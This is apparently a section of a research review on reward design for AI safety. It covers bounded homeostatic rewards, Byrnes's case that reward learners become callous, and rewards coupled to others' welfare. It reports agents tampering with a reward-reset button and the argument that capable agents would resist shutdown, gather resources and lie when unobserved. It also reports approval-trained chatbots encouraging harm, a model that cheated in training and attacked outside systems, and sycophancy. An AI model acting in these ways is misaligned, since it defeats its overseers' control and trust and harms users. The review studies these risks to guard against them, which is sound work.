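A bounded reward limits how much an agent can gain by tampering. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) tested whether this limit discourages tampering, using a small grid where the agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agent had three growing needs, which it could relieve by seeing new views, picking something up, or opening or closing a door. In half of the runs, one of its seven actions also reset all three needs to zero.

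The needs started with a combined drive of 0.75. Because the terms cancel as before, no policy could earn more than 0.75 from relieving them, however often it pressed the reset button. Reaching the goal earned up to 1 more point. On each of 200 layouts, at least one route to the goal earned more than 1.4 in total, sometimes with one or two button presses along the way, so the best policy would complete the task.

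The trained agents solved the task in 71 of 80 runs without the button, but in only 2 of 80 with it. In a second task, they succeeded in all 20 runs without the button and in none with it. With the button, they kept their needs low but otherwise acted almost at random. Many picked up the key, but few opened the door.

When the button keeps every need near zero, picking up the key brings almost no relief, so the reward no longer guides the agent towards the door. That can't be the whole explanation, because agents with no bodily needs solved the first task in 11 of 20 runs, while agents that could relieve their needs by tampering with the button solved it in 1 of 20 under the same settings.

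Penalising the agent for each press helped. With a penalty of 0.01, it solved the task in 3 of 20 runs. With a penalty of 0.1, it solved the task in all 20, although seven of those agents still pressed the button at least once per episode. However, a designer can only penalise forms of tampering that someone has thought of.

Metoyer also found compulsive behaviour in agents with no button. When needs grew slowly, none of the agents developed it. At a faster rate, 18 of 20 learned to drop the key and pick it up again repeatedly. Agents with even faster-growing needs did the same. This kept one need low, but the other two stayed close to their maximum, and the needs lowered the agents' reward by more than a point per episode. Several bounded needs should discourage such neglect, and the reward did discourage it, but the learning algorithm still produced the habit. The habit disappeared when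 Metoyer switched off a routine rescaling step in training. It also didn't last in the second task, although Metoyer had predicted it would.

### An agent that secures its target for ever

Even an agent with a modest need might want to be certain of meeting it. The online essay *Satisficers want to become maximisers* describes an agent whose score stops rising once it has made enough paperclips. The agent might count them obsessively, since each recount makes it slightly more certain that it has enough. A *satisficer*, which is content with a high enough expected score, would not need to keep counting. But if a satisficer is still below its threshold, turning itself into a maximiser could be a good way to reach it.

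The formula for the return shows how strong the incentive to seek certainty is. Suppose an agent at its target has a probability p of being 6 units short of food at every future step. The expected drive at each step is 36p, and the discounted return falls by 36p in total, whatever the value of γ.

| Chance of a shortage at each step | Total loss | Gain from making the stock ten times safer |
|---|---|---|
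| 1% | 0.36 | 0.324 |
| 0.1% | 0.036 | 0.0324 |
| 0.01% | 0.0036 | 0.00324 |

Each extra layer of security, such as another fence, is worth a tenth as much as the last. The agent will stop adding layers when the drawbacks of the next one outweigh its benefit, but if fences have no drawbacks, it never has a reason to stop. Penalising the squared distance from the target level makes this somewhat worse. A single shortage of 6 units counts as much as 36 shortages of 1 unit, which gives the agent more reason to guard against rare disasters.

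Defenders of bounded needs reply that guarding food takes time and energy that the agent's other needs also require. Critics answer that a capable agent could start a copy of itself to do the guarding while it attends to those other needs, and that this might take almost no effort. The defenders respond that the copy's side effects would still count against the original agent's other objectives, but this is true only if those objectives cover the harm in question. If nothing in the reward measures the neighbours' access to the field, the agent has no reason to leave the gate open. Bounded needs reduce what the agent gains from extreme measures, but whether it takes them still depends on what it would have to give up.

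### Choosing the targets

Homeostatic theories take an animal's targets as given and, as Hamidi and Deacon point out, rely on evolution to explain where they came from. The designer of an artificial agent has to choose the targets, the shape of each penalty and the weight of each need, and can get any of them wrong. Even a sensible target doesn't help if the sensor is in the wrong place, as with the thermostat in the hall.

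An unreachable target can be worse than no target. If the target is 10 and the environment can supply only 7, the agent will never be satisfied, and its other needs may be all that stops it from searching for more. The penalty for falling short also has no natural limit. If the penalty is the squared distance from the target, 3 units are worth 27 to an agent that is 6 units short, but 171 to one that is 30 units short. So a manipulator could deprive the agent of something and then offer relief.

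The usual reply is that a target is at least easy to change, and that an agent with many modest goals loses less when people adjust one of them. This is plausible, but neither Pihlakas's benchmarks nor Metoyer's experiments test whether such an agent would accept the adjustment. Pihlakas lists this question as a theme for future tests.

### Beyond small worlds

The evidence on whether bounded needs make agents safer comes from grids a few squares wide. Homeostatic reward has been used on a larger scale, and Yoshida and colleagues describe agents that learned from camera-like images, agents that controlled simulated bodies, and a robot that operated in the real world. These projects show that the reward can produce complicated behaviour, but they did not test what an agent does when it can tamper with its sensors or monopolise the supply of what it needs.

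The same review highlights a design in which a separate learner handles each need and the learners compete to choose the next action. This design helped agents explore and adapt in changing environments. It might also prevent the kind of fixation on one need seen in Metoyer's key-droppers, though that would need testing.

Language models have no bodies, but some of their behaviour has a sensible upper limit. For instance, developers already penalise overly long answers. One untested suggestion is to give a reasoning model five different tasks at once during training, so that it earns more reward by moving on once its work on one task is good enough. This might discourage it from fixating on a single task.

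## Rewards built on concern for others

An agent with bounded needs might take only the food it requires and still fence off the field if its reward doesn't depend on whether its neighbours eat. Some researchers therefore propose building concern for others into the reward function. In the simplest version, an agent's reward includes a fraction of whatever another agent gains. More ambitious proposals imitate the drives that may underlie human compassion and pride.

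### The case that reward learners will be callous

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that some concern for others is essential. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), he points out that the reward function is a tiny part of an agent's code but has an enormous influence on what the agent learns. For example, a board-game program that earns +1 for winning and −1 for losing learns to win, but the same program becomes an expert at losing if a programmer swaps the two signs.

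Byrnes's argument is about agents that choose their actions by reinforcement learning or by *search*, which means comparing the likely results of many possible plans and picking the best. Both methods find whatever scores well, including plans that the designers never imagined. If harming people doesn't affect the score, the agent has no reason to avoid it. A very capable agent would also have reasons to resist shutdown and gather resources, because both help with almost any goal. Byrnes expects such an agent to be indifferent to whether people live or die unless its reward gives it some concern for them. He calls these agents "ruthless sociopaths" to describe that missing concern, not to diagnose them.

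That concern is hard to write into code. Byrnes argues that a penalty for lying is the same as a penalty for getting caught lying, because a program can only subtract points for lies that something detects. He considers goals such as "human flourishing" too vague to program. Training a model to recognise flourishing brings back the problem of over-optimisation, since a capable agent will find situations that the model scores too highly.

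Byrnes makes an exception for today's language models because he thinks they get most of their behaviour from imitating people. Imitation can give them human vices, such as jealousy and spite, but it doesn't make them single-minded maximisers. He expects reward training to push them some way towards becoming such maximisers, and he has attributed the Hugging Face attack to training with automatic checkers.

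Byrnes believes that human brains also choose actions by reinforcement learning and search, but that people can care about others because evolution gave them an unusual reward function. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), he places this function mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem. It includes the drives behind compassion, friendship and spite, as well as hunger and pain. These drives evolved through selection among a vast number of brains. AI developers can't afford to repeat a large training run millions of times, so they have to design most of the reward function by hand.

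### Objections to the argument

One objection is that trained agents often don't pursue their reward. The coin-collecting agent, for instance, learned to run to the end of the level. Byrnes replies that an agent can pursue something other than its reward and still be callous. This seems right, since an agent trying to reach the end of the level has no more concern for bystanders than one trying to get a coin.

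Concern might also arise by accident. Beren Millidge suggested in 2023 that empathy is a natural by-product of learning to predict reward. An agent that has learned its own injuries are bad may give a similarly low value to seeing someone else injured, because the two situations look alike. Byrnes responds in *Against empathy-by-default* that brains easily learn different feelings about similar-looking things, such as tofu and feta cheese.

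An agent could lose such accidental empathy through the value update described at the start of this report. Suppose the sight of an injured stranger starts with a value of −1, carried over from the agent's own injuries, but brings no actual penalty. With a step size of 0.1, each sighting moves the value a tenth of the way to zero, so it is −0.12 after 20 sightings and about −0.005 after 50. Millidge's mechanism could still matter for an agent that stops learning early, but continued learning would erase the concern unless something in the reward supported it.

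Another objection is that selfish agents will behave well if good behaviour pays. The wolves that hunted together and the Q-learners that learned restraint had no concern for each other, and people already use laws and markets to keep selfish companies fairly well behaved. Byrnes accepts that incentives can work at first, but he thinks they will fail once AI systems are powerful enough to do without people, because the systems could then cooperate with one another and ignore everyone else. This is a serious worry about very powerful systems, but it doesn't make incentives useless for weaker ones.

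The evidence from language models is mixed. Hacker-Opus, which cheated in training and then attacked outside systems in simulations, is close to what Byrnes would predict. But in OpenAI's experiment with beneficial traits, reinforcement learning made a model more honest and less inclined to cheat, even in areas the training didn't cover. A reader of Byrnes's 2025 essay suggested that imitation gives a language model many possible ways to behave, and that reward training selects among them. This would explain both results. Unlike an agent that starts from nothing, a language model already has decent behaviour for a good reward to select.

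Much of the argument therefore depends on whether developers return to agents that learn mainly from reward. Byrnes expects them to, partly because people learn to drive with far less instruction than machines need. Another reader objected that a new driver already has years of experience of the world, and that engineers designed roads and cars for human drivers. The leading AI agents of 2026 are still language models that learned first by imitation, so Byrnes's most alarming conclusions are about systems that nobody has built yet.

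### Adding a share of another agent's reward

The simplest way to make an agent care about another is to change its reward to

own reward + λ × the other agent's reward

where λ (lambda) sets how much the other agent counts. At λ = 0 the agent is selfish, and at λ = 1 it values a gain for the other as much as its own.

The table shows one agent's new reward in the fishing example. The column for λ = 0 is simply its own catch in tonnes.

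| Outcome | λ = 0 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3 | 3.6 | 4.5 |
| This agent grabs, the other restrains | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| This agent restrains, the other grabs | 0 | 0.8 | 2 |
| Both grab | 1 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

If the other agent restrains itself, restraint is better when 3 + 3λ > 4. If the other agent grabs, restraint is better when 4λ > 1 + λ. Both conditions give

λ > 1/3

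In either case, restraint means the agent gives up 1 tonne and the other gains 3, so it is worthwhile if the agent values each of the other's tonnes at more than a third of one of its own. Biologists use the same comparison, called Hamilton's rule, to predict when animals will make sacrifices for relatives, with the closeness of the relationship in place of λ.

The new reward also changes what the agents learn. The two selfish agents ended up grabbing on 97% of days. If their owners then set λ to 0.5, each natural-gradient update would multiply the odds of grabbing by e^−0.5, or about 0.61. After seven updates, the agents would grab on fewer than half of days.

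This works only if both owners make the change. An agent with λ = 0.5 that shares the lake with a selfish one still gets a higher reward by catching nothing (2 instead of 1.5), so it will keep doing that while the selfish agent takes 4 tonnes a day. Its owner would soon be tempted to remove its concern for others.

The effect also depends on whom the formula includes. If two pricing agents each gained from the other's profits, they would have a direct reason to keep prices high at their customers' expense. A simulator can report the other fisher's catch exactly, but there is no exact measure of how well a person's life is going. Any number used instead would be another proxy that the agent could learn to exploit.

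### Aversion to unequal rewards

Experiments with social rewards of this kind go back to at least 2018, when Hughes and colleagues, in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, gave agents a dislike of unequal outcomes. For two agents, such a reward can take the form

own reward − k × (lead over the other) − m × (shortfall behind the other)

where k sets how much the agent dislikes being ahead, and m how much it dislikes being behind. In the fishing example, an agent that grabs while the other restrains itself gets 4 − 4k. This is less than the 3 it would get from mutual restraint if k is above 1/4, so a modest dislike of being ahead is enough to remove the temptation to exploit a cooperator. It doesn't help against a grabber, because the agent would get 0 − 4m by restraining itself and 1 by grabbing too.

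This calculation fits what Hughes and colleagues found in larger games with many steps. Agents that disliked being ahead cooperated without needing to punish anyone, but only when enough members of the group shared the dislike. They did particularly well in a game where somebody has to clean up waste for everybody's benefit. In groups of five such agents, two regularly did large amounts of cleaning, and the group earned a large total return.

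Agents penalised for earning less than others punished uncooperative agents at about the time of the offence, and even a few of them could make a whole group cooperate. They were more effective in games where everyone draws on a shared supply. Their reward resembles envy more than concern, so a reward can produce cooperation without being based on concern for others.

Overusing a shared supply brings an immediate reward, while the damage comes later, and a learning agent may not connect the two. An agent trained to dislike inequality receives a penalty as soon as it takes too much. When Hughes and colleagues delayed this penalty, its benefit disappeared. Part of the improvement therefore came from making the consequences easier to learn, not just from changing what the agents valued.

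### Noticing a need and being affected by it

More recent experiments combine concern for others with homeostatic reward. Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, asked whether seeing a partner's hunger is enough to make an agent help, or whether the hunger must also affect the agent's own reward. They based their first test on experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh.

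One agent, the Possessor, has food and chooses at each step whether to eat it or pass it to the other agent, the Partner, which can't do anything for itself. Each agent's energy is either high or low. At each step, an agent with high energy has a 10% chance of dropping to low unless it has just eaten, and an agent with low energy stays low until it gets food. The episode ends if either agent stays low for ten steps.

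Yoshida and Man compared four versions of the Possessor:

| Version | Sees the Partner's energy | Partner's need affects its reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| Cognitive | Yes | No |
| Affective | No | Yes |
| Full | Yes | Yes |

In the affective and full versions, the Possessor adds half of its Partner's drive to its own. This is the λ formula with λ = 0.5, applied to needs instead of tonnes of fish.

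The drive is about 0.05 when energy is high and 3.00 when it is low. Suppose the Possessor's energy is high and its Partner's is low. Looking one step ahead, its choices compare like this:

| Action | Possessor's expected drive | Partner's drive | Total without coupling | Total with coupling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.05 | 1.55 |
| Pass | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.37 |

A lower total is better, so the uncoupled Possessor eats and the coupled one passes. Passing gives the Possessor a 10% chance of going hungry but is certain to end the Partner's hunger, so over one step passing would be better at any weight above 0.1. If both agents are low, the coupled Possessor does better by eating first.

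The trained agents behaved much as this calculation suggests. The Possessor rarely passed food in the "none" and "cognitive" versions, and episodes stayed short. With coupling, both agents usually kept their energy up. The affective Possessor couldn't see when its Partner was hungry, so it passed food often to be safe. In the full version, the Possessor passed food mainly when the Partner needed it.

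The same pattern appeared when the Possessor had to carry food along a row of five squares, and in an open field where both agents could move, eat and share. In the field, random accidents left an agent unable to move until its partner fed it. Each agent was therefore likely to need help at some point, but without coupling neither learned to help the other.

The learning settings probably contributed to this failure. Each agent had an accident about once in 2,000 steps, and the discount factor was 0.99, so a favour returned after 1,000 steps counted for only 0.00004 of its full value. The agents therefore had almost no incentive to help each other in the hope of being helped later. The experiment shows that these agents needed coupling, but agents with a higher discount factor might learn to help each other without it.

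### Learning to read a partner's state

In the first experiments, the Possessor received its Partner's energy level directly from the simulator. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025), the Possessor had to infer it. Each agent had an outward "expression", five numbers calculated from its energy with a fixed formula. The Possessor learned to infer its own energy from its own expression, then applied what it had learned to its Partner's expression.

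The table shows how many steps both agents survived on the row of five squares, with 95% confidence intervals. The versions of the Possessor here that had access to the Partner's state saw the raw expression.

| Version | Trained to read expressions | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | 356 ± 29 | 368 ± 31 |
| Affective | 2,147 ± 558 | 1,628 ± 795 |
| Full | 2,625 ± 499 | 1,125 ± 802 |

A Partner that starts at its target and never eats lasts about 333 steps, so the cognitive Possessor did little or nothing for it. The full version clearly improved with training to read expressions, but the affective version's intervals with and without training overlap. Even an untrained reader helped the Partner survive much longer, which Yoshida and Man did not expect and can't yet explain. Perhaps a random reading still changes when the Partner eats, and this is enough to reward the Possessor for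 feeding it.

Sanyal (2026) warns that helpful behaviour in artificial agents is easy to trivialise, since an agent may help only because its reward already includes the other agent's welfare. This applies to the coupled agents, whose designers put the Partner's hunger into the reward. Sanyal still considers the central result strong. The failure of the cognitive version is probably its most useful part, since developers often try to make AI systems better at recognising emotions. Recognition alone can even do harm. The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained for approval learned to recognise which users would reward harmful encouragement, and gave it to them.

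The method also assumes that both agents express their needs in the same way, which is true of two identical simulated agents but not of an AI system and a person. An AI system that interpreted a person's face by comparison with its own internal states might misread it badly.

### Proposals for artificial empathy

Yoshida and Man's experiments test part of a broader proposal. Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023), who include Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, argued in *Science Robotics* that most work on artificial empathy teaches machines to recognise feelings or act out sympathy. They think this encourages "sociopathic" behaviour because nothing is at stake for the machine. They propose instead an AI system that is vulnerable and responds to harm to others.

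In USC Dornsife's *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?* (2026), Damasio says such a system would have to plan as if harm and benefit to others were happening to itself. It would treat certain internal variables as its "health" and try to keep them in balance, which undesirable actions would upset and good ones would restore. Damasio has a US patent on the idea, but the article describes such AI as some way off. Designers would also have to decide which actions count as undesirable and write a program to detect them, so they would still risk rewarding the wrong thing.

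Better prompts don't seem to be an easy substitute for such rewards. Roshni Lulla, a psychology student at the same university, has found it easy to prompt chatbots into callous or manipulative personalities, but says strongly prosocial prompts tend to make them neutral instead of empathetic. This is an early observation from ongoing research.

USC Dornsife also describes a study in which people came to care more about someone after that person's joy had become linked to a reward for themselves. Their concern lasted after the rewards stopped. This suggests that social rewards can create lasting concern, but the participants already had social drives, so the study is weak evidence about machines that start with none.

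*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by some of the same researchers, makes the bolder claim that care for others can grow out of an agent's efforts to stay alive, so designers might not have to add it separately. The argument starts with an agent that the world can damage and that can't come back once it has failed. To survive for long, such an agent needs *empowerment*, a measure of how many different futures it can bring about by its actions. A dead agent has no empowerment because its actions can't change what happens.

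Other agents can increase or reduce an agent's empowerment. A partner that can repair the agent, share information or lift the other end of a beam gives it more options, so the agent benefits from keeping that partner healthy. Christov-Moore and colleagues add that a vulnerable agent only partly controls its own body, so the boundary between itself and its surroundings is not fixed. It may come to treat a reliable partner almost as part of itself, and therefore protect the partner.

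The paper outlines how to study this with reinforcement learning but doesn't report an experiment. Yoshida and Man's open-field experiment is a partial test of the theory, because its agents were vulnerable and depended on each other. They didn't help each other without coupling, but they also gave almost no weight to the distant future, so it isn't a fair test.

A more basic problem is that this kind of care lasts only while the other party is useful. Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that agents may gain in the short term by restricting one another, but expect this often to backfire when agents depend on each other for a long time. Byrnes objects to relying on self-interest because people might not remain useful to a much more capable AI system. The theory also gives agents a strong drive to preserve themselves, which may be unwelcome to designers who want to be able to switch them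 off.

### Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward

Byrnes's own proposal starts from the drives he thinks make people care about each other. In *Social drives 1* (2025), he suggests that a single brain circuit produces four kinds of social reward. The kind a person gets depends on whether they see the other person as friend or enemy, and whether the other person is thinking about them.

| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about you |
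|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Sympathy Reward: their pleasure feels good and their suffering feels bad | Approval Reward: their good opinion feels good and their bad opinion feels bad |
| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude Reward: their suffering feels good | Provocation Reward: upsetting them feels good |

Sympathy Reward resembles the λ formula, except that the reward depends on how the other person seems to be feeling, and λ depends on who that person is. For an enemy, λ is negative. Approval Reward makes people want credit and avoid blame, and leads them to follow the norms of those they admire.

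Both rewards can come from thought alone. People feel bad when they learn that a distant friend is ill, and feel pride when they imagine how an admired person would see them. Byrnes uses a spider to illustrate why the brain might need this. If seeing a spider were unpleasant but knowing about a hidden one were not, people could end the unpleasantness by closing their eyes. He suggests that the reward system itself learns to treat the hidden spider like the visible one, so the unpleasantness continues. He thinks this is how people avoid losing their empathy in the way that Millidge's imagined agent would.

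These ideas explain a wide range of everyday behaviour, but they are conjecture. Byrnes knows of no study that has identified the brain cells his theory requires, and he hasn't trained an artificial agent with either reward. The experiments with coupled agents give some support to something like Sympathy Reward, but only in worlds with two agents and one kind of need. They don't test Approval Reward.

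### How these rewards could go wrong

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes considers what would happen if developers gave Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward to a very capable AI that learns roughly the way he thinks the brain does.

The first danger is that an agent with only Sympathy Reward might force pleasure on people. It wants them to feel good, and might decide that the most effective method is to strap them down and give them heroin. Byrnes thinks that even in humans, sympathy creates some temptation to cheer up unhappy people against their wishes. Approval Reward usually stops people from acting on this temptation because they dislike being the kind of person who would. An AI system would need to balance the two, since very strong sympathy would override everything else and very weak sympathy would have no effect. Byrnes argues that a workable range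 probably exists, but doesn't know where it is.

A second danger is that the agent cares about the wrong beings. It might be as indifferent to people as most people are to bacteria, or spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. People recognise one another partly by faces, voices and ways of moving, and Byrnes thinks developers could train detectors for these cues. He would tune an AI system to care about people, and rely on people wanting animals to be treated well. Anyone who thinks animals matter for their own sake might object, so choosing which beings the agent cares about is a moral decision as well as a technical one.

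Sympathy Reward can also encourage an agent to narrow its own circle of concern. Suppose seeing someone in distress lowers an agent's reward by 3 points, while helping lowers it by 1 point but ends the distress. An agent that does nothing loses 3 points, one that helps loses 1, and one that looks away loses none. Byrnes describes people doing this by averting their gaze, or by persuading themselves that the sufferer is an enemy, unimportant or really doing fine. In an artificial agent, this would be a form of reward tampering. Yoshida and Man's agents could not look away, because their partner's state always affected their reward. An obvious next experiment would be to give them that option.

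Sympathy also lets other people manipulate an agent. If its reward falls when someone looks miserable, that person can influence what it does by showing distress, real or faked.

### Honesty when nobody can check

A third danger is that good behaviour depends on the risk of getting caught. Byrnes examines this as a debate between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist argues that people are honest largely because they can imagine someone exposing them. A superintelligent system could lie without any realistic chance of exposure. If it wanted people's admiration, it might also find it easier to alter their minds than to earn it.

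The optimist answers that people also care how they would look to someone who could never catch them, such as a cartoon character. Even a very powerful agent can't brainwash a character who doesn't exist. People can also take pride in being honest and so avoid lies that nobody would mind. Byrnes concludes that such motives can survive a large imbalance of power, but that they don't arise automatically.

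Byrnes sees two ways to make an agent value honesty. The agent could take pride in whatever the people it admires value, but then it may learn to seem honest before it learns to be honest, because their reactions depend more directly on how it comes across. The flattering update to GPT-4o shows how easily approval can reward the appearance of helpfulness. Byrnes prefers the second way, which starts with an agent that dislikes being confused and enjoys understanding things. He suggests that such an agent would come to admire others who care about the truth, then take pride in sharing that trait.

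This is the most speculative part of his proposal. He is unsure of the mechanism even in people, and admits that the idea appeals to him partly because it describes his own temperament. The resulting plan is to build an AI system that wants to understand the world and tell people what it finds. He writes of this plan, "I hate it and expect it to fail", but he considers the alternatives worse.

### Leaving out spite

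Byrnes would leave Schadenfreude Reward and Provocation Reward out of an AI system. The λ formula shows why, since an agent with a λ of −0.5 gains half a point for every tonne that another agent loses. It would give up 1 tonne of its own to destroy 3 of the other's, for a net gain of 0.5 points. That trade is worthwhile for the agent at any λ below −1/3.

Removing these drives might have drawbacks. In the experiments by Hughes and colleagues, agents that disliked being behind kept groups cooperative by punishing offenders, and people's anger at rule-breakers may play a similar role in human groups. An AI system that never wants to punish anyone could be easy to exploit, like the fishing agent that restrains itself while its rival takes everything. But its owners could enforce rules on its behalf, and it seems better for a harmless AI system to be cheated sometimes than for a powerful one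 to enjoy revenge.

### Connecting the reward to real people

To build any of this, developers would need a way to connect the reward to what people feel. Byrnes describes several possibilities. The AI system could have human-like emotions and use them to understand people's emotions, as Yoshida and Man's agents did in a very simple form when they learned to read expressions. Or it could learn to predict human behaviour from videos. Researchers would then search its internal activity for the patterns that represent emotions and link those patterns to the reward. Byrnes leans towards this second approach. Both would benefit from a detailed model of human emotions, which doesn't exist yet.

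Developers must also decide how long to keep correcting the system's idea of what people feel. If they keep updating it from new examples, a capable agent may eventually find situations where the examples reward the wrong thing. If they stop, the world and the agent's understanding of it will keep changing, and the old labels may no longer mean what they once did. Byrnes considers both options unacceptable and has not found an alternative.
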